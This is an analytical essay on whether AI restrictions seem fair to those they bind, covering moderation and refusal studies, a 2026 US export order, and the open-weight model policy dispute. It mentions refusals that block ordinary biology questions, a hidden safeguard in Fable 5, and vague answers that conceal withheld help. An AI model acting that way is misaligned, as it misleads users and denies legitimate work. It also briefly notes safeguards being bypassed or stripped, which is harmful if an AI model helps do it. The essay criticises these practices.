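Within 90 days, 22% of users had broken a rule again. Those who felt more fairly treated were less likely to do so, with a standardised coefficient of −0.05. The researchers recorded reoffending as 1 or 0, and its standard deviation was 0.42. About 20% of users who rated the process one standard deviation fairer than average would therefore reoffend, which is 2 percentage points (0.05 × 0.42) below the overall rate.

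A diagram in the paper gives the coefficient as −0.07, which would make the difference about 3 percentage points, but it is small either way. Users who "strongly agree" that the process was fair would be perhaps 6 to 11 points less likely to reoffend than those who "strongly disagree". By comparison, each additional violation in the previous six months went with a rise of about 4 points. Fairness and past violations together explained only 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

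An effect of 2 percentage points can still be worth having. If a platform removes posts by a million people, that means 20,000 fewer repeat offenders, and treating people politely takes little effort. But the same effect would do little for a filter on dangerous biology, where one determined attacker can do more harm than thousands of careless users.

Most of the participants also thought that Twitter had treated them badly. Their agreement with seven statements about fair treatment, such as "Twitter treated me with respect", averaged 2.16 out of 5. Yet Twitter recorded no further violation for 78% of them in the next three months. Some had presumably stopped tweeting or escaped notice, and others may have feared a ban. Still, people who feel unfairly treated evidently don't automatically break the rules again.

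People's overall sense of fairness was tied more closely to the seven aspects of how they felt Twitter had treated them than to whether they agreed with its decision. Agreement was linked to reoffending only through that sense of fairness. Of the seven aspects, feeling respected had the strongest correlation with reoffending (−0.09), and having had a chance to give one's point of view had the weakest (−0.03). This would suggest that AI companies achieve little with a comment form alone, though the differences are too small to base a policy on.

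Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation took part, and they may differ from the rest. Twitter paid for much of the research, and Katsaros and Meares were part-time contract advisers to the company. The researchers acknowledge that a survey of this kind can't establish cause. Someone who dislikes all authority may rate any process as unfair and also break more rules, and better treatment wouldn't change that person much. In the same data, people who cared more about speaking freely reoffended more, and those who cared more about feeling safe reoffended less. Both links were about as strong as the one with fairness.

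### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

Criminologists have argued over the same problem for longer, in research on the police rather than Twitter. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed that research for an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13, 2017). They accepted that people who feel fairly treated by the police nearly always consider them more legitimate, and that people who consider the police legitimate mostly report obeying the law more. But they found no good evidence that people obey the law more after the police change how they treat them.

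Tyler replied that experiments in psychology and management make such an effect plausible, and that police forces needn't wait for more proof. Nagin and Telep answered that Tyler had conceded their main point, since both sides agreed that direct evidence from policing was scarce. The two sides still disagreed about how plainly to tell policymakers this.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reached a similar conclusion after three more years of research, though they found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes. They also gave two reasons for doubt besides the shortage of randomized experiments. People form their view of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, so one courteous encounter is unlikely to change it much. And nearly everyone already accepts that robbery and assault are wrong, so politer policing can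 do little to strengthen that belief.

The doctoral thesis *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality* has since tested part of this chain, using a randomized trial of Scottish policing and several online experiments. It concluded that fair treatment does affect how legitimate people think the police are. That link is easier to show than the one from legitimacy to behaviour. The essay *The limits of procedural justice* is as sceptical as Nagin and Telep about whether fairer policing improves cooperation. It adds that tactics that do win compliance also need moral scrutiny. An AI company could likewise use courteous messages to win acceptance for a limit that mainly protects its sales.

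Nagin and Telep's two objections apply differently to AI. Hardly anyone grew up with an opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI, so a few refusals may shape a user's view of the company more than a few traffic stops shape a view of the police. The rules are also less obviously right. Most people already think helping to build a biological weapon is wrong, but many see nothing wrong with asking how a virus spreads. If fairness affects compliance with any rules, it is probably those restricting such questions, which well-meaning people break because they see no point in them.

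However, Tyler's theory suggests that fair treatment may matter less to AI companies' customers. Katsaros and colleagues explain that people care about fair treatment partly because it shows that they belong to a community and have standing in it. When dealing with outsiders, people care more about what they get. A Twitter user may feel part of a community, but a customer who asks a model for help with a spreadsheet probably doesn't. The Scottish thesis weakens this objection somewhat. It found that fair treatment worked by giving people a sense of personal power rather than through shared identity, and a customer can feel powerless without feeling any loyalty to the company.

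### Complying and going quiet

If a user stops posting after having a post removed, the platform records no further violations, but the user has been silenced rather than persuaded. Researchers studying Reddit can distinguish users who leave from those who stay and follow the rules because they can see who keeps posting.

Jhaver and colleagues found that Reddit users who had read a forum's guidelines, or received an explanation for a removal, were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. SMGI's guide describes a related study of 32 million posts, which estimated that explaining every removal could make later removals 20% less likely. Explanations from bots and people worked equally well. Moderators chose which removals to explain, so the users who got explanations may already have been more cooperative.

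Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, classified how users behaved after 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. They counted a sharp drop in posting as self-censorship, an unusually high rate of further removals as resistance, and neither as compliance. Removals by bots led to more compliance and less self-censorship than removals by people, and messages from an anonymous team account were the most likely to drive users away. Bots may handle more of the simple cases, such as a missing tag in a title, which are easy to fix. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people necessarily resent a rule more when software enforces it, as AI filters do.

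Longer explanations were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask anyone how fair the removal seemed, so their data can't show whether perceived fairness explains any of these patterns.

### How people react when a model refuses

A Twitter user whose post is removed has already broken a rule, whereas a model usually refuses a request before anything has happened, and often refuses someone who meant no harm. Most experiments on refusals have measured how people felt rather than what they did next.

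Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans judge 3,840 answers from a chatbot. Each person was given an innocent or a malicious reason for asking a question that sounded harmless. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. The chatbot then answered in one of five ways:

- It answered in full.
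- It gave a vague, general answer without mentioning that it was holding anything back, which the researchers call partial compliance.
- It refused and gave a reason.
- It refused and offered help with something related.
- It refused flatly.

People liked the full answer best and the flat refusal least, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. The vague answer lowered ratings on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as the flat refusal did. Refusing with a reason or an alternative came in between. People's reactions depended far more on whether the answer matched what they expected than on the motive they had been given.

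The participants were role-playing, and the experiment didn't track what they did afterwards. Its closest measure of behaviour was a question about whether they would use the chatbot again. Treating the vague answer as the best way to refuse is also a problem, because it works by giving an illusion of cooperation. Anthropic did something similar with the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which infuriated researchers when they found out. Participants rated each answer right after reading it, so the ratings can't show how they would feel if they learned that the vagueness was deliberate. People may be satisfied with a restriction only because they haven't noticed it, in which case their satisfaction isn't evidence of whether they accept the rule.

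How often a model refuses also matters. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each saw 18 answers from a system that refused never, rarely or often. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Giving a reason made rare refusals more acceptable, but not frequent ones. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, not for safety, and people may judge the two differently. But if the result carries over to safety refusals, better explanations wouldn't have made Fable 5's first biology filter more acceptable, because it blocked almost every question a biologist asked.

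The wording of refusals may make matters worse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that most refused by telling the user the request was morally wrong instead of citing a company rule. They did not measure how users reacted. Since feeling respected had the strongest link with reoffending on Twitter, a virologist might well mind a lecture on ethics more than a plain notice that the company doesn't allow the question.

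Refusals can hurt most when someone is asking for emotional support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI models for mental health support and 21 professionals such as therapists, then interviewed 16 of them. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the effect of refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07. The two groups combined rated the long-term effects (4.07) higher than the short-term effects (3.49). With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers also took their example refusals from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are more likely to appear.

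Only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal. The researchers asked them to recall how they felt and what they wished had happened, but didn't observe what anyone did afterwards. Like the experiments, the study therefore provides evidence about attitudes, along with users' memories. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, reports that some users have called these refusals "arbitrary", which is close to calling them unfair. It gives no evidence on whether those users then tried to get around the safeguards.

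### What users did next

One study does measure behaviour after a refusal, though only the next step in the conversation. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse one user's question and answer a nearly identical one from another user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment, searching two large public collections of chats for similar risky questions and comparing how often people wrote again after a refusal and after an answer.

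The chats covered 15 models, most of them now old. Some models appeared in both collections, and 13 combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of people who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, while the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

Whether someone keeps chatting after a refusal doesn't show whether they complied with it. In one of the six unclear cases, people seemed if anything more likely to write again after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. Someone who leaves may have accepted the refusal, given up in disgust or switched to a rival's chatbot. Kireyev didn't measure how fair users thought the refusals were. An AI company could go further by asking a sample of refused users how fairly it had treated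 them, then counting their attempts to evade the filter over the next three months, much as Katsaros and colleagues did with Twitter's records.

Bengio and colleagues report that many open-weight models with their safeguards removed are in circulation, but this doesn't show that anyone made or used these models because they thought the restrictions were unfair. Some people may resent the restrictions, while others want privacy, are curious or intend to commit a crime.

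Nobody has yet shown that people evade AI restrictions because they think the restrictions are unfair. The social media studies make it plausible that fairer treatment would reduce evasion a little, mainly among people who mean no harm. This would indirectly help a company, because a disguised question would be a better sign of an attacker if fewer honest biologists disguised theirs.

### Developers and companies

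A developer whose product runs on someone else's model has more to lose than an ordinary user, and is therefore more likely to comply out of necessity. A small firm that thinks the ban on building competing models is unfair can't easily ignore it if the firm's product would stop working the next day. But the firm can plan to move to another supplier, so the AI company can infer little from the firm's present compliance about what the firm will do in a year.

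Large companies can obey a rule and fight it at the same time. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed a US government order to cut off foreign customers while it was contesting the Pentagon's designation in court. When fines and contracts are at stake, a company's lawyers will usually insist on compliance, whatever its executives think of the rule.

A sense of unfairness probably affects voluntary cooperation more than compliance with rules. Tyler argues in the podcast that people who consider the police legitimate also report crimes and testify in court. Similarly, an AI company might warn a regulator about a danger that the law doesn't require it to disclose. A company that feels persecuted could file every report on time but leave out the most useful information. Users can also choose whether to cooperate. A researcher who finds a hole in a filter can tell the company privately or publish it,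 and may be less inclined to help if the company turned down their application without explanation. Both cases are extrapolations from research on neighbourhoods and police, and neither has been studied in AI.

### States and the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes close to a natural test of whether states comply less with rules they think unfair, because nearly every country joined it even though it allowed only five of them to keep nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

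Countries complied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they believed in its aim. A country could dislike the privilege the treaty gave five nuclear powers and still prefer that its neighbours had no nuclear weapons. Most other members gave up little, because they could not have built a bomb, and some, such as Japan and West Germany, had little choice because they relied on American protection. Members were also promised help with nuclear energy, and inspections gave them some assurance that others weren't diverting material to weapons. A state may therefore accept an unequal rule if it gains from the rule and can see that its rivals are keeping to it.

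Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the countries that most wanted the bomb stayed out, broke the rules or left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. India complained that the treaty was discriminatory, but this may not have been decisive, since India had also fought a war with China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb two years later. Iraq joined and then ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

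The other members resented the slow pace of disarmament but mostly responded lawfully. In 2017, 122 countries challenged the inequality by voting to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, rather than by building their own.

The nuclear treaty is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for international limits on AI. Most governments never wanted nuclear weapons, but nearly all of them want advanced AI for their hospitals, companies and armies, so they would lose much more under an unequal rule. Inspectors can measure the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb. The large numbers of chips needed to train a frontier model are also hard to hide, but a copied set of weights fits on a few disks. The treaty's members also agreed to be bound and got something in return. A country that loses access to a model through an American order hasn't agreed to anything, and has good reason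 to look for another supplier.

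## How the charge of gatekeeping shapes the politics of open-weight models

Open-weight models suit countries and companies that want access nobody can cut off, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer or a government later decides. Critics of access restrictions expect people who have seen a closed model withdrawn to place more value on models that can't be. If officials then propose to restrict open-weight models too, these critics expect the proposal to look like protection for the companies that sell closed ones.

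A simple calculation illustrates the first step. Suppose a closed model is worth $50,000 a year more to a firm than the best open one, and losing access without warning would cost the firm $1 million. The firm should choose the open model if it thinks the yearly chance of losing access is above 5%. It could also keep using the closed model and hold an open one in reserve, in which case usage figures would not change even if many customers were worried.

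### The June export order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

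A reported security flaw triggered the order. Another US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and make them find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* notes that a week after the order, outsiders still couldn't tell whether officials had acted out of concern for national security, disdain for Anthropic or both.

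The order's legal basis was also doubtful, so in Beetham's terms it was open to challenge on legality, whatever its purpose. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner who uses software over the internet isn't receiving an export, as long as no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

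On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

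The order doesn't fit the usual charge of gatekeeping, because it took a leading company's newest products off the market. But a hospital in Lyon that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service regardless of who benefited from the order. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

### Ng's prediction and what has happened since

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, saw the order and Anthropic's earlier hidden limit on Fable 5 as demonstrations of the same power to control access. He predicted in June that other countries, including American allies, would invest more in alternatives such as open-source models. As evidence, he cited China's chip industry, which had made slow progress until the United States limited its access to foreign chips, and the United States' search for rare earth minerals,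 which sped up after China threatened to withhold them. Ng didn't predict that the national alternatives would succeed, since training a frontier model is hard.

Some organisations did respond as he expected. Lawfare reports that the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". RUSI reports that a group of British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and that the European Commission announced a package of measures on technological independence. Both announcements came within weeks of the order, but programmes of that size take months to prepare, so the order can hardly have caused them, though it may have strengthened the case for them. Latin America's Latam-GPT, a regional model that RUSI also mentions, dates from February.

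Figures on use are even harder to interpret. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, lists Chinese models as the three most popular in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers compare and buy access to models. It attributes Chinese models' growth among US companies to low prices and adequate performance. Developers who use a comparison site probably care more about price than most customers do, and the October ranking doesn't show whether anything changed after June.

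Many American start-ups had also adopted Chinese models for their low price before the order, when no frontier model had yet been switched off. In July, Republican senator Tom Cotton cited a March estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure is hard to reconcile with a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which just under half of founders said they used open-weight models of any kind to power their products. The higher figure may describe only start-ups that already use open models.

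There is good evidence that the order damaged trust, but there appear to be no published figures on how much any government or company has spent because of it. Researchers could compare foreign and American customers of the same marketplace before and after 12 June. If fear of Washington mattered, foreign customers should have moved towards open-weight models faster than Americans with similar budgets.

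An open-weight model also protects its users less than the argument suggests. The developer can't take back the version they have, but it can decline to publish the next one. In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI. Their chairmen write in the foreword that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A country that switches from Claude to a Chinese model to escape one government's control may come to depend on another government's decisions.

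### Kimi K3, Sacks and Ball

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), even sceptics thought it roughly as good as the best public models of early 2026. It also cost far less to use than the leading American models. Two advisers with experience of the Trump White House drew very different lessons from it.

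David Sacks cited Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a post arguing against regulating American developers. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets the post as a reply to that proposal, warning that Chinese developers will go around approval gates while Americans build them. This is a fair warning about the harm such a law might do, but no approval law was in force while Moonshot was catching up, so K3's performance isn't proof that such a law would have held American companies back.

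Dean Ball criticised Anthropic's hidden limit in June and then became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In that role, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because free copies discourage companies from investing in the frontier. He expected that if open models came to dominate, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism".

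Ball's argument depends on how soon an equally good free model appears. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model and earns $100 million a month from it, after running costs, until someone releases a free equivalent. The company makes a profit of $800 million if that takes 18 months, but loses $400 million if it takes six. Investors who expect a free equivalent within six months will want to fund a cheaper model or a different business.

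Stout replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are worth the price, and that Linux, a free operating system, became the basis for Android and much of the cloud-computing industry. He thinks Ball can't consistently claim both that frontier models are valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to build them. But both can be true if customers value frontier models highly and the company that builds them has only a few months to charge for them. Stout's objection to banning Chinese models is stronger. A ban would give a few American firms what he calls a "legally protected moat", and Ball works for one of them.

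On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible if this amounted to theft. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, so any copying must have been fast. Stout points out that the alleged wrongs were the use of fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and that a Chinese company could just as easily have used both to build a closed model.

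### The letters of July

News reports that the administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models drew public charges of gatekeeping. According to The Standard, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump and Lutnick through the new Little Tech Association. They wanted targeted safeguards and warned that a ban wouldn't stop the models from spreading elsewhere. One member, Suhail Doshi, said a ban would make hundreds of companies collapse at once and would benefit Anthropic, because start-ups would have to pay it more. The Atlantic Council quotes what appears to be the same letter, dated 22 July, which warned that denying start-ups these models would "entrench incumbents".

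Two days later the chip maker Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They asked officials to avoid premature restrictions and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. They also defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

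OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, their absence quickly became the story, and both joined within days. That left Anthropic as the only leading frontier company outside the campaign. PPC Land puts the number of signatories at 77.

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with its critics that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for stricter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

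Masnick wasn't persuaded, and in the full title of his article he accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. This is an exaggeration, but chip controls and limits on distillation would slow down Anthropic's cheapest competitors. They might also reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. Amodei argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the Chinese models are open, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only the army has.

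Cotton (2026) sent Lutnick a third kind of letter on 29 July. He wanted strict chip controls, support for American open models, and a ban on Chinese models for all federal contractors, which would extend the defence department's existing ban on DeepSeek. He feared hidden flaws in the Chinese models and American dependence on them. The ban would be much narrower than the one the start-ups feared, because a company that didn't work for the government could still use K3.

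| Who | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | No ban on Chinese open-weight models | Cheaper models for their products |
| Nvidia | No early restrictions on open models | More customers for its chips |
| Anthropic | Chip controls, limits on distillation, tests for all capable models | Slower progress by cheap competitors |
| Cotton | A ban for federal contractors and support for American open models | Political credit for opposing China |

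Forlini (2026) observed in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone in the dispute had an interest. She suggested that OpenAI, which sells closed models, may have opposed a ban because it didn't want the government deciding which models companies may offer. The AI researcher Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that all sides kept the debate shallow to avoid exposing complications that didn't suit them.

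### The case against releasing weights at the frontier

A safety restriction on open weights is easiest to defend when a model has a dangerous ability that no other published model has yet. Developers can't recall published weights, so they can't correct the mistake if a test misses a danger.

Amodei and the signatories of Nvidia's letter accept this but disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a dangerous ability. The signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers gain more, particularly in biology. An attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, but defending against it would take years even if everything went well. He wants each model tested before release to settle the question.

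The evidence from cybersecurity became much stronger in September. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks on computer systems about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee chairmen also say that users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

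The chairmen also cite break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are evidence that criminals use open models, though the attacker might have succeeded with other tools. Defenders can download Zhipu's model too, and nobody has counted the attacks it has helped them prevent. The chairmen are prominent critics of China and are trying to persuade, but the technical comparison comes from a developer and fits the assessment of the US standards institute, NIST, which called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

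Withholding the model also gave companies in Project Glasswing those five months to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a model with similar abilities. The delay helps a bank that installs repairs promptly, but it would help much less against a new virus.

### Treating models behind the frontier differently

Most participants in the July dispute would not restrict weaker open models. OpenAI and Meta already followed a similar practice in 2025. In July, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a "public good" and supported exempting the less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, from mandatory tests.

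Restrictions on publishing model weights can be relative or absolute. A relative rule would let developers publish weights that trail the best closed model by, say, five months. An absolute rule would let them publish any model that lacks certain dangerous abilities, however close it is to the frontier. Suppose a closed model becomes able to design a dangerous pathogen in January. The absolute rule would prevent a developer from publishing a model with the same ability, but the relative rule would allow it in June, even though the ability would be just as dangerous then.

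A threshold that rises with the largest models might satisfy Sacks on Anthropic's draft bill and would spare start-ups, but it would eventually exempt models that were dangerous enough to restrict a year earlier. In some fields that danger falls over time, because defenders repair the flaws that older models can find. A sensible rule would therefore let thresholds for cyberattacks rise as defences improve, but keep those for pathogens fixed until there was good evidence that defences had caught up.

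Opponents of restriction object that liability would jump sharply at any such line. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that an open developer who crosses it could face unlimited liability for what strangers do with the model, with no clear way to comply, while closed developers can monitor their users. It proposes instead that developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with public institutes and record the reasons for their decision. Amodei also wants tests before release, and the Just Security commentary on Chinese models describes a near-consensus in favour of testing. The main disagreement is over who decides what happens after a bad result.

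Even a test that treats open and closed models alike would be harder for open ones to pass. If a closed model answers questions about pathogens, its developer can add a filter and try again, while an open developer has to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. This difference comes from how the two kinds of model work, and it would exist even if no closed developer had lobbied for the test. The charge of gatekeeping would be stronger if the test covered abilities that are merely valuable, such as writing software.

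A test that only American companies must take would also do little about models such as K3. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because an epidemic would threaten China as well.

### The August framework and the November disclosure plan

On 4 August, under a June executive order, White House officials showed the leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) report that the framework left out open-weight models made by American companies. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although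 officials could review an open-weight model later if its abilities improved sharply.

The government asks to test models that a company can still withdraw and exempts those the company can't, which is almost the reverse of what the safety case supports. The exemption does little harm while American open models are well behind the frontier. If one caught up, a review would have to happen before release to be of much use.

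The White House hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check how officials justified the exemption. This makes the framework hard to defend against suspicions of favouritism towards either closed or open companies.

The government did not impose the ban on Chinese models. By mid-October it had not put Moonshot or other Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, and it had no comprehensive new policy on the practice, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic added its own technical defences against copying, including stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

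In November officials considered a much milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that officials hoped to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and no decision appears to have followed by early December. Airbnb said it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese ones through approved American providers. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

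The House committees' report came out on 20 November, the same day as the news of the disclosure plan. Its recommendations include building an American alternative to Chinese open models, finding out where companies are running the Chinese ones, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit copying. Three of these four are compatible with leaving the models free to download. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They expect a model inside other products to be harder to trace than a radio on a mast.

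### The fight over encryption exports

The United States had a similar dispute in the 1990s about encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export so that foreign governments and criminals couldn't hide their messages from American spies. Companies often made a strong version of a program for American customers and a weak one for everyone else. The weak version typically used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break one of these keys in eight days.

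US export controls on encryption were hard to enforce for the same reason that released model weights are hard to recall, which is that people can easily copy and share them. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Supporters also printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it into computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

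The history of encryption controls offers critics of AI restrictions some encouragement. The controls burdened honest companies more than determined adversaries, and foreign competitors filled the gap. The weakened versions also did lasting damage. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys. Free publication also still has some legal protection. Stout notes that freely published software generally falls outside the export rules and that the main law on economic emergencies exempts informational materials, so a ban on downloading K3 might not have survived in court.

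But encryption is mostly a defensive tool. If everyone has it, everyone's messages are safer, and the main drawback is that the police and spies can read fewer of them. The benefits of a model that can design a pathogen don't outweigh the harms in the same way. The companies' interests were also different. In the 1990s the largest American software firms opposed export controls on encryption because they were losing foreign sales, so critics could accuse only the government of wanting control. In 2026 some of the companies that recommend safety rules also sell closed models that might gain from those rules, which makes the charge of gatekeeping easier to believe.

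### How much the charge changed policy

The charge of gatekeeping had its clearest effect on what companies were willing to say. OpenAI and Google signed a letter late, after critics noticed that their names were missing. Amodei wrote a post denying that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. Neither step required the companies to give up much. OpenAI and Google still sold closed models, and Anthropic kept its existing positions on chips, distillation and testing.

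Its effect on government decisions is much harder to find.

| Decision | Most likely reasons | Possible part of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the June order | Anthropic accepted the government's conditions | None visible |
| Not banning Chinese models | Low prices for American users, industry lobbying, relations with Beijing, legal obstacles | Gave start-ups and large firms a shared argument |
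| Exempting American open models from testing | Competition with China, and probably lobbying | The exemption came 11 days after Nvidia's letter |
| Considering disclosure of Chinese models | Fear of dependence on China | None visible |

The letters may not have stopped a ban, because the government may never have seriously planned one. According to The Standard, a White House official called the earlier reports of government plans baseless speculation, though officials often say such things about plans they have dropped.

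Competition with China explains officials' treatment of open models better than concern about gatekeeping does. Officials exempted American models from testing and looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones. Concern about gatekeeping would have given them reason to treat both alike, because a start-up that loses a cheap model is worse off wherever the model came from. Many defenders of openness also made competition with China their main theme. Nvidia's letter had American leadership in its title, and the Brookings commentary on open weights calls policies that impede domestic open models the greatest single threat to that leadership. These writers seem to have thought that officials would care more about competition with China than about Anthropic's profits.

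Price also mattered. Many American companies had already built products on Chinese models because the models were cheap, so a ban would have harmed a large group of voters, investors and donors. Doshi claimed that hundreds of companies would collapse, a warning that would have had some force even if no incumbent stood to gain. The charge of gatekeeping gave opponents of a ban someone to blame, which probably helped unite start-ups with much larger companies, such as Microsoft and Meta, that they would otherwise have seen as rivals.

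The charge of gatekeeping is also hard to separate from lobbying, because lobbyists used it as an argument. Private records of the meetings before 4 August might show whether officials exempted open models because they feared entrenching incumbents, wanted to compete with China or thought the models too weak to test. An American open-weight model at the frontier would reveal more, because officials would have to decide whether to ask for a test before its release. Nvidia, Anthropic and the start-ups would each have to say whether they still held the views they expressed in July.

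## What makes a restriction acceptable to the people it binds

Many critics of gatekeeping accept that some AI abilities need limits, so part of the dispute is about how companies and governments impose them. There are eight common proposals for improving this, though none of them helps if the limit itself is useless. They are to tell users when a limit applies, give reasons for it, publish the criteria for entry, hear appeals, arrange independent review, set expiry dates, give researchers and small defenders access, and let the public participate.

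### How much a fair process can achieve

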